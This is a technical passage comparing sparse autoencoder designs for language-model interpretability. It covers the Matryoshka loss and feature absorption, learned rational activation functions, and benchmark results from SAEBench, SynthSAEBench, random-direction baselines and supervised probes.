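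Within a single design, reconstruction could also improve while some measures of concept quality got worse. Larger dictionaries recovered more of the loss and had higher automated interpretability scores, but absorption worsened in every design, only slightly in Matryoshka. Spurious correlation removal also worsened with dictionary size in most designs but generally improved in Matryoshka.

The best L0 depended on the measure. Scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were best at values above 400, while sparse probing scores were sometimes best at moderate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, and recommend comparing designs over a range of L0 because a difference at one value may not hold at others.

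### How much of the ranking is reliable

Two of Matryoshka's five wins are on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, which Chanin advises against using. The audit tested both measures on 35 autoencoders trained on artificial data, where the true concepts are known. With ten latents set to zero, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well the dictionary matched the true directions (−0.03). For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 with ten latents set to zero but −0.64 with 500. With ten, a perfect dictionary also scored lower on this measure than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

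Sparse probing did better. With one latent, its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with dictionary quality for concepts that the autoencoder had room to represent. With 16 latents, the scores barely distinguished the autoencoders, because nearly all exceeded 99% even though the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The measures also agree much better on large differences than on small ones. When Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with quite different settings, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44. Among four close variants of Matryoshka, it was 0.08. Each variant was trained with three random seeds, and a different variant scored best on one-latent sparse probing with each seed.

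Matryoshka's lead therefore comes mainly from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. RAVEL's overall score varied little between repeated evaluations. The absorption gap is large, though the audit did not cover absorption. On the smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's advantage in spurious correlation removal disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a small model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

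### Matryoshka changes the training, not the activation function

The Matryoshka autoencoder in SAEBench uses BatchTopK, so comparing it with plain BatchTopK shows what a change in training can do without a change in activation function. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the method, whose loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the nested groups of latents:

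$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the sum runs over several group sizes up to the full dictionary. The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the word "short" contains two perpendicular directions of strength 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. The inner group has a latent for "starts with S", and a latent for "short" lies outside it. The "short" latent can either absorb the first-letter direction or leave it to the general latent:

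| | Error of the inner group | Error of the full dictionary | Total | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" latent absorbs the first letter | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Each latent represents one direction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary training counts only the error of the full dictionary, which is zero with or without absorption, so the pressure to use fewer latents favours absorption. The Matryoshka loss favours keeping the directions separate, but this requires an extra active latent. That leaves fewer latents for everything else, which helps explain why Matryoshka reconstructs less well at the same L0.

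The effect can be much larger than that of changing the activation function. In the SoftSAE experiments at a target of 80 latents, BatchTopK had about a quarter less absorption than TopK, while Matryoshka had almost 90% less than BatchTopK.

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka does not guarantee that the same useful latents appear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels. It may also replace some absorption with hedging, because its inner groups are small dictionaries, where hedging is worst.

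### Letting training choose the shape

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (June 2026) makes the opposite change. It starts from a trained autoencoder and replaces its activation function with one whose shape training can adjust:

$$z_i = C_{\text{out}} \max\left(0,\ \frac{P(s_i/C_{\text{in}})}{Q(s_i/C_{\text{in}})}\right)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are polynomials of degree 9 and 8, and $Q$ is always at least 1, so the fraction stays finite. All latents share the same curve, so it adds only 20 parameters, made up of 18 coefficients and the two scales $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$. The curve starts as an exact copy of ReLU or a close copy of a threshold. The whole autoencoder then trains on about 20 million more tokens, with L0 held near its original value.

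The extra training might improve any autoencoder, so the experiments include a control that gets the same training but keeps the shape fixed. These are the results on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, with squared errors multiplied by 100:

| Original design | L0 | Error, original | Error, shape fixed | Error, shape learned | Rise in prediction loss, original | Rise in prediction loss, shape learned |
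|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 | 0.404 | 0.187 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 | 0.125 | 0.105 |

Learning the shape cut ReLU's error by 35%, TopK's by 5% and JumpReLU's by only 2%. The control shows that little of the ReLU gain came from the extra training. Results were similar on Gemma 2 2B at much higher L0, where ReLU's error fell from 0.743 to 0.229, TopK's from 0.793 to 0.754 and JumpReLU's from 0.468 to 0.464.

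When training started from ReLU, the activation function developed a smooth jump near zero, much like JumpReLU's. This suggests that a threshold followed by a straight line is already close to the best shape for reconstruction, at least when all latents share one curve. Replacing TopK's ranking of scores with a function that gives each latent a fixed cutoff did not raise the error, so a trained TopK autoencoder can reconstruct just as well without the ranking. These results provide little evidence about sparsemax, which calculates a new threshold for each input.

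Better reconstruction did not measurably improve how well the dictionary captured concepts. In the paper's one test of this, classifiers using the whole dictionary were 93.71% accurate with the learned shape and 93.69% with the original ReLU. This is weak evidence, though, because a classifier with access to every latent can do well even if no single latent matches a concept.

### When the training recipe outweighs the activation function

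Two autoencoders with the same activation function may have been trained quite differently. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 3.9 million latents from public collections for six language models. They focused on latents that respond to a single word or its close variants, because these are easy to match across autoencoders. They removed one latent's contribution at a time from the model's activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the corresponding word.

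In Llama Scope, which uses TopK, the word stayed within twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of the latents removed, as if other latents made up for the loss. The same was true of only 62% to 71% of latents in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2. But the activation function may not be the cause, because the collections cover different language models and Gemma Scope's figure for the small Gemma 3 1B was 91%.

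Two further comparisons used the same language models for both designs:

| Comparison | Matching | Latents | Larger effect | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU, public collections | Same words | 627 | BatchTopK | 0.12 |
| TopK and JumpReLU | Same layer and dictionary size | 142 | JumpReLU | 0.20 |

The effect sizes are for changes in the word's rank, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. BatchTopK's lead over JumpReLU was larger, at 0.36, on a measure of the effect on later layers.

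Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function can't explain the differences between collections, which leaves training data, dictionary size and other parts of the recipe as possible causes. The reversal is less clear because BatchTopK and TopK are different functions. The controlled comparison also covers only one early layer of one model, and its result is only modestly significant (p = 0.036). Still, it is a good reason not to attribute a difference between two public collections to their activation functions.

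A broader comparison supports this. Cho and colleagues tested eight designs at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the share of single-word latents was between 0.92% and 0.99% in each.

### A benchmark with known concepts

Artificial data allow a direct test of whether better reconstruction means better latents. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated 768-dimensional inputs from 16,384 known concepts, with about 34 present in each input. Some concepts are much more common than others, and many are correlated. About two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies, in which a specific concept such as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is.

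The comparison covered five sparse autoencoder designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit. Each had 4,096 latents and was trained at L0s from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting. Matching pursuit has no separate encoder. It selects the latent that best fits the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains until it has selected the allowed number of latents.

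Matching pursuit explained the most variance, but its F1 scores were poor and its directions matched the true ones poorly. Matryoshka reconstructed poorly but had the best F1, peaking at about 0.88, and its directions matched the true ones best. Its scores fell at low L0, apparently because many latents died. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close on every measure and had nearly identical F1 at L0s of 20 and 25.

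The researchers then varied the number of dimensions to see why matching pursuit reconstructed so well. Concepts overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, so the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected. Matching pursuit explained more, but its F1 and directions got worse, because it had learned to use accidental overlaps between concepts to reduce the error. A more powerful way of choosing latents can therefore improve reconstruction while making the latents less meaningful.

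ReLU ranked higher than usual in one variant of the data, where the strength of each concept varied a lot between inputs. ReLU's directions matched the true ones best in this variant, but every design's F1 fell because weak concepts were hard to tell from interference.

SynthSAEBench assumes that every concept is a single direction, so it can't test SpaDE's claimed advantages on other kinds of concept. It would still be a practical test for sparsemax, because training an autoencoder takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. Comparing sparsemax with other designs at the same L0 would require adjusting the score scale.

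### Comparisons with random directions

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder can score when part of it is random. They made three restricted versions of each design. One keeps the decoder's random starting directions, one lets each decoder direction move only until its cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.8, and one keeps the encoder's random starting directions. The other parts train normally. These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160:

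| | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.641 |

No single restricted version comes close to the trained ones on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they describe the restricted versions as matching the trained ones.

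The restrictions are also looser than they sound. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, but after such a turn its cosine with that concept can reach about 0.6. Sparse probing uses only the encoder's activation values, and two of the three versions train the encoder freely. The random encoder is therefore the fairest baseline for that measure. It scores 63.8% with one latent, compared with 50% for guessing and 72.1% for full training.

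Even so, the baselines show that these measures barely distinguish between activation functions. Fully trained JumpReLU autoencoders explained 85.2% of the variance, the same as BatchTopK, and scored 70.4% on one-latent sparse probing and 0.722 on RAVEL. The 1.7-point difference in probing between the two is smaller than the spread between random seeds, and much smaller than the 8.3-point difference between a trained encoder and a random one.

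Reconstruction error was again a poor measure of how good the decoder directions were. BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders whose decoders stayed near their random starting directions explained about as much variance as fully trained ReLU autoencoders, so a better activation function can make up for worse directions.

TopK recovered far more true concepts than the other designs on the same team's artificial data, but it showed no such advantage here. Its restricted versions also scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its earlier success came from the simplified data. TopK may instead learn better directions on real activations, with these measures too insensitive to show it.

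### Comparisons with supervised probes

A linear classifier trained on labelled examples shows roughly how well a concept could be detected. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained such classifiers for the 4,096 most common concepts. The classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. Every concept in these data is a single direction, so curved or otherwise complex concepts can't explain the gap. The size of the dictionary may explain part of it, because the dictionary has room for only a quarter of the concepts, which encourages hedging.

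Language models show a similar gap. Chanin cites a 2025 finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that probes built on a few latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations. This held even when labelled data were scarce or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data, conditions in which one might expect a good dictionary to help. On RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues report a score of 0.87 for a supervised method, compared with the 0.72 that BatchTopK and JumpReLU reached in the random-baseline experiments.

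SAEBench's own baseline for sparse probing, which uses individual dimensions of the model's activation vector, is much weaker and scores 65% on Gemma 2 2B. All the autoencoders clearly beat it, so their latents detect concepts better than the model's raw dimensions do.
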